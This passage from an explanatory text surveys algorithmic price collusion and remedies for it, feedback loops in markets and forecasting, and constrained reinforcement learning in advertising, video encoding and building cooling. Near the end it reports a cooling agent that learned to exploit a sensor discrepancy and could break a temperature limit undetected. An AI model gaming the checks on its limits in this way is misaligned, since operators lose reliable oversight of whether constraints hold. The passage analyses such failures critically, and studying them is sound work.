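European law offers another route through Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids firms to abuse a dominant position and does not require an agreement. Several firms can hold such a position together if they tacitly coordinate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on September 3, list four relevant factors. The firms need a shared understanding of how to coordinate, a way to observe one another, a credible deterrent against deviating, and enough protection from outside competitors and powerful customers.

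The Commission writes that AI can make rivals' conduct easier to observe, and that algorithms from platforms or other third parties can help dissimilar firms coordinate. It adds in a footnote that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. So far, the Commission has rarely enforced Article 102 against tacit coordination.

Even if the firms were found to be dominant, their high prices would be illegal only if they had also abused that position. The guidelines concern abuses that exclude competitors, such as pricing below cost to drive out a rival. Customers who paid too much would need a case about excessive prices. The guidelines' test for dominance is relevant to such a case, but they do not explain how to prove a price is excessive.

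The deterrence factor could also be hard to apply to learning agents. The Commission does not require proof of actual retaliation, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may be a sufficient deterrent. A seller could respond that a better-planned series of price cuts would still have been profitable, or that its agent had stopped trying lower prices.

### Audits that measure regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing a seller's prices for *regret* instead of looking for an agreement or a threat. A seller has regret if it would have earned more at another price, given what its rivals charged. In the two-shop market of Calvano and colleagues, each shop earns 0.322 per period when both charge 1.775. Either could earn 0.353 by charging about 1.60 while the other stayed at 1.775, so its regret is 0.031. When both charge the competitive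 price of 1.473, regret is zero.

The auditor checks each price separately, for example by asking whether a different price would have earned more in total over the days when the shop charged 1.80. A simpler test would compare the seller's total profit with what the best single price would have earned over the whole period. In a refined version of the proposal, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) show that this simpler test is too weak, because a rival can manipulate a seller that passes only this test into charging supracompetitive prices.

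To measure regret, the auditor has to estimate what other prices would have earned. In the original version, the seller must therefore try every price occasionally, with known probabilities. The refined version drops this requirement, and the auditor instead assumes the highest regret consistent with the records. A seller can then skip prices that its data already show to be unprofitable, but it can't pass the audit simply by never testing a lower price.

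The main advantage of this audit is that the auditor does not need to know why prices are high. An agent can fail the audit because it has learned that rivals retaliate against price cuts, or because it has stopped exploring. A firm can also fail because bad software leads it to overcharge. Failing such a firm may be a reasonable way to encourage better software, but it is a harsh basis for a cartel fine.

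The main weakness is that regret depends on the seller's costs. If the shop that charges 1.775 claimed a unit cost of 1.35 instead of its true cost of 1, its price would look like the best reply to its rival, and the shop would pass the test. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting claimed costs to a reasonable range for the industry. That would work better for gasoline, which has a published wholesale price, than for hotel rooms.

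### Platform rules that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can make undercutting more profitable by controlling which sellers its customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that give more exposure to sellers that cut their prices. Under the simplest rule, the platform shows only the cheapest offers. In simulations with Q-learning agents, the full benefit could require a rule that also depends on past prices, for example one that lets a seller that cuts its price keep the prominent position until it raises its price again. This stops the agents from taking turns in that position and sharing the profits.

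*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* tested whether agents trained under such rules would still compete once the rules were removed. In the ordinary two-shop market, the profit gain was 0.07 for agents trained with the simple rule and 0.04 for those trained with the history-based one, compared with 0.88 for agents trained with neither. But after training with the simple rule, one shop charged about 1.45 and the other 1.72, so some customers still paid well above the competitive price.

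These rules do not work for gas stations or landlords, whose customers do not all come through one platform. Hiding sellers also reduces choice, and a platform that earns a commission on the value of sales may not want the lowest prices.

### Training agents not to retaliate

The same paper's main proposal, CURB, changes the agents' training. It compares the prices an agent sets after a rival's low price with those it sets at other times, and subtracts a penalty from the reward if the two patterns differ. Suppose an agent always charges 1.54 after a rival's low price and 1.80 at all other times. The difference is 1, the maximum. If the agent charged 1.54 after only half of the rival's low prices and 1.80 after the rest, the difference would be 0.5.

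In the two-shop market, a maximum penalty of 0.05 per period changed little, 0.10 partly reduced collusion, and 0.2 brought profits almost to the competitive level. These results are roughly as expected, because each shop earns only 0.114 more per period at the monopoly price than at the competitive one. A market with three shops needed a maximum penalty of 0.5. The method also worked with agents that used neural networks.

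The penalty alone was not enough, because two agents that never retaliate can still both settle on a high price. CURB therefore adds invented records in which an agent undercuts its rival and the rival does not respond. The invented records alone had almost no effect, but combining them with the penalty nearly eliminated the extra profit.

The profits in these records come from the simulation's demand formula, which a real firm would not have. A firm would also have to accept lower profits, so regulators would probably need to require the method and check the training. The method could do harm in a changing market. If a supplier cuts its prices and one shop passes on the saving, customers want the other shop to follow, but the penalty discourages agents from responding to price cuts.

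### Separating familiar agents

Regulators could also require firms to retrain or replace their agents at different times, because simulated agents lost most of their extra profit when paired with unfamiliar agents. Regulators would not need to understand either agent's policy, but they would have to order changes more often if agents adapted quickly. Replacement would do little against language models that reach high prices within their first few dozen periods together.

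### Prohibit the algorithms or wait for proof

In *Developing competition law for collusion by autonomous artificial agents*, Harrington (2018) argues for prohibiting pricing algorithms that keep prices high by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. Courts look for communication between human sellers because they cannot observe a manager's strategy. An agent's policy is easier to examine, since an investigator can enter a rival's price cut and see how the agent responds. Firms could run the same test before using an agent, and customers would not have to wait years for proof of a conspiracy. Requiring access to the software is also realistic, because the proposed judgment would let the Justice Department inspect Willow Bridge's pricing code.

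Deciding what to prohibit is difficult. A shop that matches its rival's price cuts may be competing or punishing the rival, and a forced-cut test cannot reliably distinguish the two. A ban on punishment would also miss high prices that have other causes. Harrington's proposal includes research in simulated markets on what distinguishes collusive algorithms from competitive ones, but the disputes over Q-learning suggest that this work is far from finished.

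The case for waiting is that nobody has shown separately trained agents to have raised prices in a real market. Pricing software can also help customers. For example, repricing tools on Amazon at first lowered prices. A broad ban could remove these benefits to prevent a harm that may be rare. Existing law can already address many cases of pooled data.

The case for waiting is weaker if nobody collects the evidence. Researchers in Germany had to guess which gas stations used pricing software, and a regulator investigating separately trained agents would start with the same problem. A more modest first step than a ban would be to require large sellers to record which software set each price, which prices it tried and what the product cost. These records would provide much of the data that a regret audit needs.

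## Runaway feedback between an agent, its market and its data

In runaway feedback, each action an agent takes distorts the market or the data that its next action is based on, so a small error grows. Sellers profit when pricing agents keep prices high, but runaway feedback can also hurt the firm that runs the agent.

In the simplest cases, each round multiplies the error by a constant factor. If a shop's price starts $1 too high, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the error to 35 cents after ten rounds, while a factor of 1.1 increases it to $2.59. The two pricing rules may look almost identical, and the problem is hard to see in any single round.

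An agent that has made only five sales at a new price may badly misjudge that price, but error from ordinary learning noise tends to shrink as sales accumulate. In a feedback loop, more records can make the estimate worse, because the earlier error helped produce them. A firm can check for a loop by holding the decision fixed for a few rounds. Noise will continue, but drift caused by the agent's decisions should stop.

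The bubbles that planning agents created among trend followers and the price increases from demand models that omit competitors both came from this kind of feedback loop. Other loops involve competitors' rules, competing agents, sales records and supply chains.

### Two booksellers and a missing price limit

The best-known case involved two fixed pricing rules and no learning. In April 2011, someone in a biologist's laboratory searched Amazon for the out-of-print textbook *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how the biologist worked out the sellers' rules by watching the page.

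Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

The prices grew by about 27 percent a day, doubling in just under three days. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The recorded prices fit the formula closely. Bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57 when the pattern became clear, and the formula puts it at about $23.7 million eight rounds later, which matches its peak on April 18.

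Each rule made some sense alone. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Bordeebook had far more customer ratings, and Eisen suspects that it did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, in which case it would have needed a markup. Neither rule depended on whether the book was selling.

The loop ended on April 19, when profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook followed at $134.97. The sellers probably lost little more than the chance to sell one book each. If bordeebook's software had capped its price at $500, a new climb from $134.97 would have stopped in the sixth round. Weekly updates would have slowed the climb but not stopped it, because the multiplier would still have been above 1. A lower limit is also useful, since two sellers that each undercut the other by 1 percent will drive the price toward zero.

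A learning agent rewarded for profit would have had the advantage of recording that nothing sold at $1 million. But it could have taken a long time to learn from the missing sales, because a rare textbook may go unsold for weeks at any price.

### The Flash Crash

A fixed rule also contributed to the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, a much more serious episode in which US stock prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, released their findings that September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). They found that a large trader had used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures in an already nervous market. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

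Trading volume can be high even when there are few willing buyers. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If short-term traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although nobody new wants to hold them. The investigators found this kind of rapid reselling among high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second.

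*The Flash Crash*, a study based on records that identify who made each trade, reports that more than 80 percent of US retail advisors surveyed in June 2010 blamed overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading. The study itself concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the three previous days. The two accounts are compatible, because a trading strategy can stay the same and still feed a loop once another program responds to the volume it creates, just as neither bookseller had to change its rule.

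A price limit in the selling program would have stopped the feedback loop where it started. Instead, the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The SEC then worked with exchanges on rules that pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far. A pause gives buyers time to return and people time to intervene, though it doesn't correct anyone's trading rule.

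### Advertisers that compete for the same shoppers

Learned policies can also interfere with one another. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, tested agents that bid for places in Alibaba's search results. For each search, the system multiplies the predicted chance of a purchase by a dollar amount that the agent picks every hour. If that amount is $20 and the chance is 3 percent, the bid is 60 cents. The agent's state includes the remaining budget, the hour and recent results such as clicks and costs. Its reward is the value of the purchases that follow.

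The team first tried the agents on ten ads that shared no keywords and so did not compete with one another. Purchases per unit of advertising cost were 35 percent higher than with Alibaba's existing bidding method. In a live test on 1,000 ads that did compete, the gain was only 6.3 percent. When the team added a shared reward based on the results of all the agents, the gain rose to 13 percent.

The shared reward discourages bids that merely move a sale from one advertiser to another. Suppose an agent raises its bid and its ad wins a $20 purchase that another ad would have won. The agent's own reward rises by $20, but the two ads' combined purchases do not change. If the agent is also rewarded for the combined purchases, it has less reason to raise its bid.

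Zhao and colleagues suggest only that competition could explain the smaller gain, and they are right to be cautious. The ten ads were selected separately, and their results ranged from a 10 percent loss to a 65 percent gain. Their simple average is 29 percent, so the published 35 percent is probably a weighted average. The test on 1,000 ads took place on a single day.

The price per click is also evidence against a bidding war. It was 3.4 percent lower with the self-interested agents than with the existing method, and a bidding war should have raised it. A simpler explanation is that ten agents can each find neglected shoppers, while a thousand agents trained the same way look for the same ones.

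The agents had also learned their policies in a simulator, from auctions recorded a day earlier, before using them in the live test. The test therefore shows how learned policies interact, but not what happens when a thousand agents keep adapting to each other in the market. A second Alibaba study, *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (2018), also found on recorded data that coordinated bidding achieved better overall results than self-interested bidding.

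A shared objective is practical for Alibaba because it runs the bidding for all these advertisers. Independent firms could not easily adopt one. If competing advertisers agreed to bid less aggressively, they could face the same cartel laws as sellers.

### Forecasts that reduce their own sales

A firm can create a feedback loop without any competitor when its decisions determine which sales it records. In the standard example, an airline sells identical seats at a high and a low fare. The number of seats it holds back for people who will pay the high fare is called the *protection level*. If this is too low, the airline sells cheap tickets to people who would have paid more, and if it is too high, the plane leaves with empty seats.

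Suppose a plane has 60 seats and 50 people want to fly. All of them would pay $400, but they buy a $100 ticket if one is available. The airline wrongly assumes that high-fare and low-fare customers are separate groups. For simplicity, assume it reserves as many seats for the high fare as it sold at that fare on the previous flight.

| Flight | Protected seats | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue |
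|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | $20,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 | $17,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 20 | $14,000 |

On the first flight, the airline protects every seat for high-fare customers, which is the best choice. It then sees 50 high-fare sales, concludes that ten protected seats were unnecessary, and offers them at $100. Ten customers switch to the cheap seats, so the airline records even less demand for expensive ones. By the sixth flight, it protects only ten seats, and everyone pays $100 for a total revenue of $5,000, although the customers are still just as willing to pay $400.

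The numbers come from *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis that uses a slower forecast. Its airline keeps the sales records of all past flights and follows a standard rule of protecting a seat if the chance of selling it at the high fare is more than $100 / $400, or 25 percent. The protection level drops only when at least three-quarters of the recorded flights had lower high-fare sales. It still falls through the same steps, but each step takes about four times as many flights as the one before. Revenue reaches $5,000 on flight 257, after more than eight months of daily flights. Slower updating gives the airline more time to notice the problem but does not remove it.

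*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) derives mathematical conditions under which this decline occurs. An earlier summary with the same title (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) simulates a plane with 100 seats and a low fare that is 70 percent of the high one. The best protection level was 95, and the airline's incorrect model would have chosen 70, a moderate error. When the airline kept updating its forecast from sales, the protection level fell to the worst possible value, and the airline earned less than it would have without updating.

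In the 60-seat example, the decline depends on having fewer customers than seats. With 70 customers instead of 50, an airline that could count everyone who asked for a high-fare ticket would keep raising its protection level until it protected the whole plane. But the protection level can also collapse when demand exceeds capacity, as it did for the simulated 100-seat plane, which attracted about 150 customers per flight on average.

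This loop arises in conventional forecasting, and the evidence for it consists of proofs and simulations. Kleywegt and colleagues write that some practitioners knew of the effect, but report no measured loss from a real airline. A reinforcement learning agent rewarded for total revenue could avoid this particular mistake, because its reward would be $20,000 when it protected 60 seats and $17,000 when it protected 50. It would lose that advantage if it trained in a simulator built on the airline's incorrect demand model.

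The direct remedy is a model in which customers can switch between fares. When Eijken simulated a standard method extended in this way, the decline was smaller but did not disappear. The airline could also vary its protection levels at random and compare the results. Suppose it protects all 60 seats on one flight in ten and records 50 high-fare sales on each of these flights. If it only adds these flights to its other records, they remain a small minority and the protection level still falls. The trials help only if the forecast accounts for how many seats the airline protected on each flight.

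### Demand hidden by empty shelves

Shops face a similar problem when they run out of stock. A shop that sells its last coffee maker on Thursday records no sales on Friday, however many people ask for one. Statisticians call such records *censored*, because they show only that demand was at least as high as sales.

Suppose weekly demand is 40 units in half the weeks and 60 in the other half, and a shop stocks its average recorded sales. It starts with 50 units, the true average demand. In busy weeks it sells out at 50, so its recorded average is (40 + 50) / 2 = 45. With 45 units in stock, the average falls to 42.5, and with 42.5 it falls to 41.25. The stock settles near 40, and the shop misses 20 sales in every busy week, none of which appear in its records. In this example, stocking 20 percent more than the initial forecast would prevent the decline, because 60 units cover demand in the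 busy weeks.

*Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) found the same pattern with a common forecasting method. After a stockout, the stock level fell step by step and lost sales accumulated. The paper calls this result unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct the forecast. An automated system that orders a million items removes much of that protection.

*Censored Data Forecasting* develops a better forecast, which treats sales in a sold-out week as a minimum estimate of demand. Amazon and Alibaba estimate the unmet demand before they train their ordering agents. A shop can check such estimates by deliberately overstocking a random sample of products for a few weeks. The extra stock takes up some storage space, but its sales show directly how much demand the shop was missing when it sold out.

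### Orders that grow along a supply chain

In a supply chain, one firm's order is the next firm's demand, so a mistake can grow as it passes from shop to factory. Economists call this growing variation in orders the *bullwhip effect*. Researchers measure it by dividing the variation in orders at one stage by the variation at the stage before. According to *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, a ratio above 1 means the variation is growing.

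Suppose customers have been buying four cases of beer a week and start to buy eight. The retailer wants to hold two weeks of sales in reserve, so it orders 16 cases: eight to replace what it sold and eight more to raise its reserve. The wholesaler sees orders jump from four cases to 16. If the wholesaler, distributor and factory all follow the same rule, the wholesaler orders 40 cases, the distributor orders 112 and the factory brews 328. The next week customers again buy eight cases, the retailer orders only eight, and the wholesaler has far too much beer.

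Slower updates greatly reduce the swings. If each firm raises its forecast by only a quarter of the change it sees, the orders are 10, 13, 17.5 and about 24. The swings still grow at every stage, but by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. However, firms also respond late when demand has really changed.

The *Beer Game*, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, reproduces this chain with four players who cannot talk to each other. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments take about two weeks. Human players reliably produce the bullwhip effect. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment by Croson and Donohue (2006) in which sharing inventory data reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

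Learning agents have produced mixed results in simulated supply chains. In *Collaborating in a competitive world* (2025), reinforcement learning agents with separate policies dampened the swings. When the agents shared a single policy, they bought close to the maximum allowed whether demand was high or low, so the order limit determined how much they bought more than the policy did.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four positions to language models in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. Some did well on average. With no special training, agents based on Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had costs 77 percent below those of student teams. But their orders varied greatly between runs of the same game, and the variation grew toward the factory and over time. This happened even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so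 the agents must have created the variation.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. To test whether this explained the variation, the researchers asked the model for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer. The variation persisted. An unusual order changes the stock and the backlog, so the agents at later stages respond to a different situation. The model also made systematic mistakes that choosing the most common answer could not remove, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring beer already on its way.

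A spending limit was the simplest effective remedy. When agents could not order more than their budget allowed, costs fell by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 percent for Qwen-3 4B, which was already much less prone to extreme orders. Showing every agent the current customer demand also cut costs, by 7 to 38 percent depending on the model. A five-week history with an analysis of its swings greatly helped an older model, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone.

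Reinforcement learning reduced the instability further. Long and colleagues trained one shared Qwen-3 4B model on records from all four positions in simulated games. Over 30 repeated games, the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and the highest cost from 2,847 to 1,353. When they trained a separate model for each position instead, orders became only slightly steadier and extreme orders remained.

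The paper presents this as evidence for rewards based on the whole chain's costs, but in its own comparison the best version rewarded each agent for reducing its own later costs. The successful and unsuccessful methods therefore differed mainly in whether one model learned from every position in the chain. That is easy to arrange in a simulator or within one company, but independent firms would have to pool their records. A shared policy is also not enough by itself, since the agents that bought too much in *Collaborating in a competitive world* were the ones that shared one.

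### How much of the harm came from learning

The clearest failures in real markets came from fixed rules with no price limit. The booksellers' software had no maximum price, and the selling program in the Flash Crash had no minimum price. Of the two, only the Flash Crash did serious harm. Alibaba's agents are the only learned policies in this group with live results, and competition was associated with a smaller gain, not a loss. In the Beer Game, reinforcement learning made the language models' orders steadier.

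This record probably makes learning look safer than it is. Firms rarely publish their failures, and most deployed agents have limits that prevent extreme actions, so the shortage of spectacular failures is weak evidence of how agents without such limits would behave.

Limits are also much less effective against feedback loops in the data. An airline's protection level can fall from 60 to zero without leaving the permitted range, and each step agrees with the latest sales figures. This decline is harder to notice than a price of $23 million because it is slow and looks like weak demand. Preventing it requires data that the policy did not shape, such as sales under randomly varied prices or stock levels, and a model that accounts for the decisions behind each record. Learning agents are more exposed to this problem than fixed rules because they keep drawing conclusions from data they helped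 create.

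## Budgets, comfort limits and other constraints that agents break

A price cap would have stopped the two booksellers' prices from climbing, because software can check a price before posting it. Other business limits apply to results that are known only after the agent acts. For example, an advertiser may want each sale to cost less than $20 in advertising, or a building manager may want the cooling water to stay below 45°F. An agent rewarded only for sales or energy savings has no incentive to stay within these limits, and every common way of adding them has weaknesses.

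### What an average limit allows

A *constrained decision problem* has a reward to maximize and at least one cost to keep under a limit:

maximize expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit

The cost can be anything the firm wants to restrict, such as money spent or minutes above a certain temperature. The limit applies only to the *expected* cost, so the actual cost can often exceed it. If an advertiser sets a limit of $100 a day, an agent that spends $50 on half the days and $150 on the rest satisfies the constraint, even though it breaks the daily cap half the time. The advertiser may not mind if the month's total is right. The problem is more serious in a data center that alternates between too cold and too hot, because the cold hours don't undo the damage from the hot ones.

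Designers can guarantee a limit on an agent's actions by blocking the forbidden ones. For example, an advertising platform can refuse any bid above $2 and stop bidding when the budget runs out. But designers can only predict whether an agent will meet a limit on outcomes, such as the average cost per sale. *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (2025) notes that the true advertising cost per sale is known only after all the bidding ends. A campaign that has spent $180 on ten sales by the evening is within a limit of $20 per sale. If the next $60 brings only one more sale, the average rises to almost $22, and the advertiser can't recover the money.

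It makes little sense to teach an agent a limit that software can enforce. In the simulated warehouse of *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems for constrained agents, agents trained with several methods learned only gradually to keep their orders within the permitted size. One line of code could have cut oversized orders to that size from the start.

### Penalties and their price

The simplest way to handle an outcome limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose each dollar of advertising earns 30 cents in profit. If the penalty is 20 cents for each dollar above the daily cap, the agent still gains by overspending. A penalty of 40 cents stops this, but only until a holiday raises the profit to 50 cents per dollar. A very large penalty may make the agent stop bidding early to avoid any risk of crossing the cap.

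Treating every violation as a complete failure makes learning harder still. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a study of agents that switch power lines, explains that such an agent learns only whether it failed, not how to improve, and often settles on an overly cautious policy. The study instead penalizes the share of lines and connection points outside their limits. This lets the agent learn from small improvements, but it turns a hard limit into a soft one.

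A *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ, adjusts the penalty during training. The agent maximizes

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and after each round of training the software updates the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + η × (average cost − limit), or zero if that is negative

Here η is a small step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violation, which rises when the cost is over the limit and can fall when the policy is safely below it. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) found fewer violations with learned multipliers than with fixed ones in a simulated power plant. The agent at first met power demand by breaking temperature limits, then learned to stay within them as the multipliers rose.

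The penalty rate λ may never settle, however. Suppose the advertiser's agent can spend either $50 or $150 a day, λ starts at 0.25 and η is 0.002. Each dollar of advertising earns 30 cents and incurs a 25-cent penalty, so the agent spends $150. The $50 overspend raises λ to 0.25 + 0.002 × 50 = 0.35. The penalty on each dollar now exceeds what it earns, so the agent drops to $50 and λ returns to 0.25. The cycle then repeats, so spending averages exactly $100 but exceeds the daily cap every other day. If the agent could spend any amount and each extra dollar earned slightly less than the last, λ could settle at a value that made $100 the best choice.

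Delay causes similar swings in real training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the standard update responds only to accumulated error. If spending is above the limit but falling fast, λ still rises and pushes spending too low. They added terms for the size of the current violation and for how quickly spending is changing, which damped the swings on a standard benchmark.

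*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognized challenge, even with a single multiplier. Using a neural network to learn a different multiplier for each situation makes the instability worse, partly because a high penalty near a hazard can spread to safe situations that look similar.

### A video encoder that competes with its own past

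A video encoder has to make the picture as good as possible while keeping the *bitrate*, the amount of data per second, under a target. The right penalty for exceeding that target is different in almost every case. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called MuZero-RC that chooses a compression setting for each frame. If the agent uses too much data on a person sitting still, it may have too little left for the sports highlights that follow.

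The team also trained a version with a Lagrange multiplier, but the multiplier was hard to tune, and no single value suited every video and target. A penalty strict enough for a fast-moving sports clip could ruin the picture in an easy one.

MuZero-RC scores each attempt at compressing a video against the agent's own past results, so its designers don't have to choose a penalty for overshooting the target bitrate. For each pair of video and target, the system keeps running averages of the agent's picture quality and overshoot. If the new attempt or the past average exceeds the target, the attempt scores +1 when it overshoots by no more than the past average. If both are within the target, it scores +1 when its quality at least matches the past average. Otherwise it scores −1.

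Suppose the target is 500 kilobits per second and the agent's past attempts at a video averaged 520. A new attempt at 510 counts as a win even if the picture is worse. Once the average is within the target, new attempts that also stay within it are judged on picture quality. The agent therefore learns to meet the limit first, and a difficult video needs no special penalty because each attempt is compared only with the agent's own record on that video.

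The researchers tested the agents on 3,062 five-second clips, each at nine target bitrates, and compared them with the standard control in libvpx, a widely used open-source encoder.

| Method | Over the target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of the target | Data needed for the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | 64.0% | 6.1% | 71.3% | baseline |
| Lagrange multiplier | 25.8% | 25.5% | 0.7% | +256% |
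| MuZero-RC | 20.3% | 2.0% | 84.1% | −4.7% |
| MuZero-RC, also rewarded for using less data | 16.1% | 2.3% | 70.1% | −6.3% |

The multiplier version exceeded the target much less often than libvpx, but nearly all its violations were large, and in most other cases it left much of the permitted data unused. It was almost never close to the limit, like the advertiser that spends either $50 or $150.

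The gap between 20 percent for MuZero-RC and 64 percent for libvpx also overstates the practical difference, because most of libvpx's violations were small, and Mandhane and colleagues consider small ones acceptable. For violations above 5 percent, the rates were 2 percent for MuZero-RC and 6 percent for libvpx. MuZero-RC still broke the strict limit in one case out of five, so a service that needed a guarantee would have to check each file and re-encode some.

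Few businesses can redo a decision that way. The training method also requires several attempts at the same video and target, but a shop can't repeat the same day with a different price, except in a simulator.

### Filters and DeepMind's cooling controller

A filter checks each action just before it takes effect. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes replacing an unsafe action in a data center with the nearest safe one. If the agent requests air at 27°C and the safe maximum is 25°C, the system sends 25°C. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a system that first imitated existing controls and then corrected the agent's actions in this way. It had far fewer temperature violations than an agent trained with penalties in the reward, and still saved substantial power.

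This kind of correction requires knowing which actions are safe. When the limit is on outcomes, the filter has to predict what each action will do. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google did this in two buildings with Trane, which supplies building controls.

The agent ran each building's chiller plant, which cools the water that carries heat out of the rooms. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. It had to respect 59 limits on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings.

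The controller first generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all 59 limits. Ten neural networks then predict the energy use of each combination and the highest or lowest value that each restricted reading will reach. For an upper limit, a combination passes only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks predict a peak of 44.5°F on average. If their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3°F, adding it to the average gives 44.8°F and the combination passes. If the standard deviation is 0.8°F, the sum is 45.3°F and the controller discards the combination. The agent therefore has to stay further from the limit when the networks disagree more.

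The controller usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar margin for uncertainty. It explores 5 percent of the time, choosing among the combinations that passed the filter. If no combination passes, the building's existing rules take over. They also take over if a reading breaks its limit by more than a tolerated amount. Operators can switch the agent off at any time.

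The tests took place on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the agent and the existing rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and left out the two hours after each handover. The agent used about 9 percent less energy than the existing rules at one site and 13 percent less at the other. The comparison was fairly demanding because engineers had improved those rules beforehand.

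The agent met the limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the existing rules did. Some limits were so tight that both broke them. The result supports the claim that the agent saved energy without making comfort worse, but not the claim that the filter prevented every violation.

### Where the filter can fail

The safety margin measures how much the networks disagree, so it offers little protection when they all make the same mistake. Early versions of DeepMind's networks often ignored the agent's settings. The existing rules had rarely changed many of the settings, so the networks could fit the past data well using only the weather and other measurements. A network like that predicts the same water temperature for every setting, so a filter based on it can't separate safe settings from unsafe ones.

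The engineers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions changed as cooling experts expected. Ordinary accuracy measures had not revealed it. They then selected the networks' inputs by hand and trained the networks only on data from the agent's own decisions, which were more varied.

The filter also predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, a limit meant to protect the equipment, so turning one off could leave the building short of cooling long after those 15 minutes. The engineers used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run.

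A limit is also only as reliable as the sensor that checks it. The thermometers inside the chillers sometimes read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which determined whether the water met its 45°F limit. The agent learned that it could set the chillers to 47°F and still meet the limit. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction, which it is if the main sensor is right. But if the main sensor reads too low, the agent is saving energy by breaking the limit without the controller detecting it.

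### Limits on the worst cases

A *tail limit* restricts the bad days directly. A common measure, conditional value at risk, is the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. For the advertiser that spends $50 or $150, the average over the most expensive 5 percent of days is $150. A tail limit of $100 therefore rules out a policy that the average limit allows.

Rawat uses the same measure in a simulated inventory problem, where demand averages three units in most periods but ten in about one period in five. A neural network learns the range of possible returns from each order, not just the average. The firm can then choose orders by their average return over the whole range or over only the worst 5 percent, without training a new network.

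The worst cases are hard to estimate because they are rare. A year of daily records has only about 18 days in its worst 5 percent, and these may not include a severe heat wave or a major sales event. A worst-case limit has to hold in every scenario the designers list, so it doesn't require estimates of how likely each one is. It can still fail in a scenario they left out, and preparing for very unlikely ones can be expensive.

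### Violations after conditions change

Meeting a limit in training shows only that an agent can meet it under the training conditions. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses simulated diabetes patients, warns that safety guarantees from training may not hold when the agent is used under different conditions.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, measured this in simulated power systems. In one test, an agent decided every half hour which of 54 generators to run and how much power each should produce. One version was rewarded only for low cost. Another used multipliers to discourage overloaded lines and shortages of reserve capacity. The researchers compared both with two simple rules, then reduced line capacity or raised demand without retraining the agents. The table shows the share of half-hours with overloaded lines.

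| Policy | Daily cost in normal conditions | Normal conditions | Line capacity down 15% | Demand up 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rewarded only for low cost | £1.58 million | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Cheapest generators first | £2.89 million | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| Agent with multipliers | £3.50 million | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
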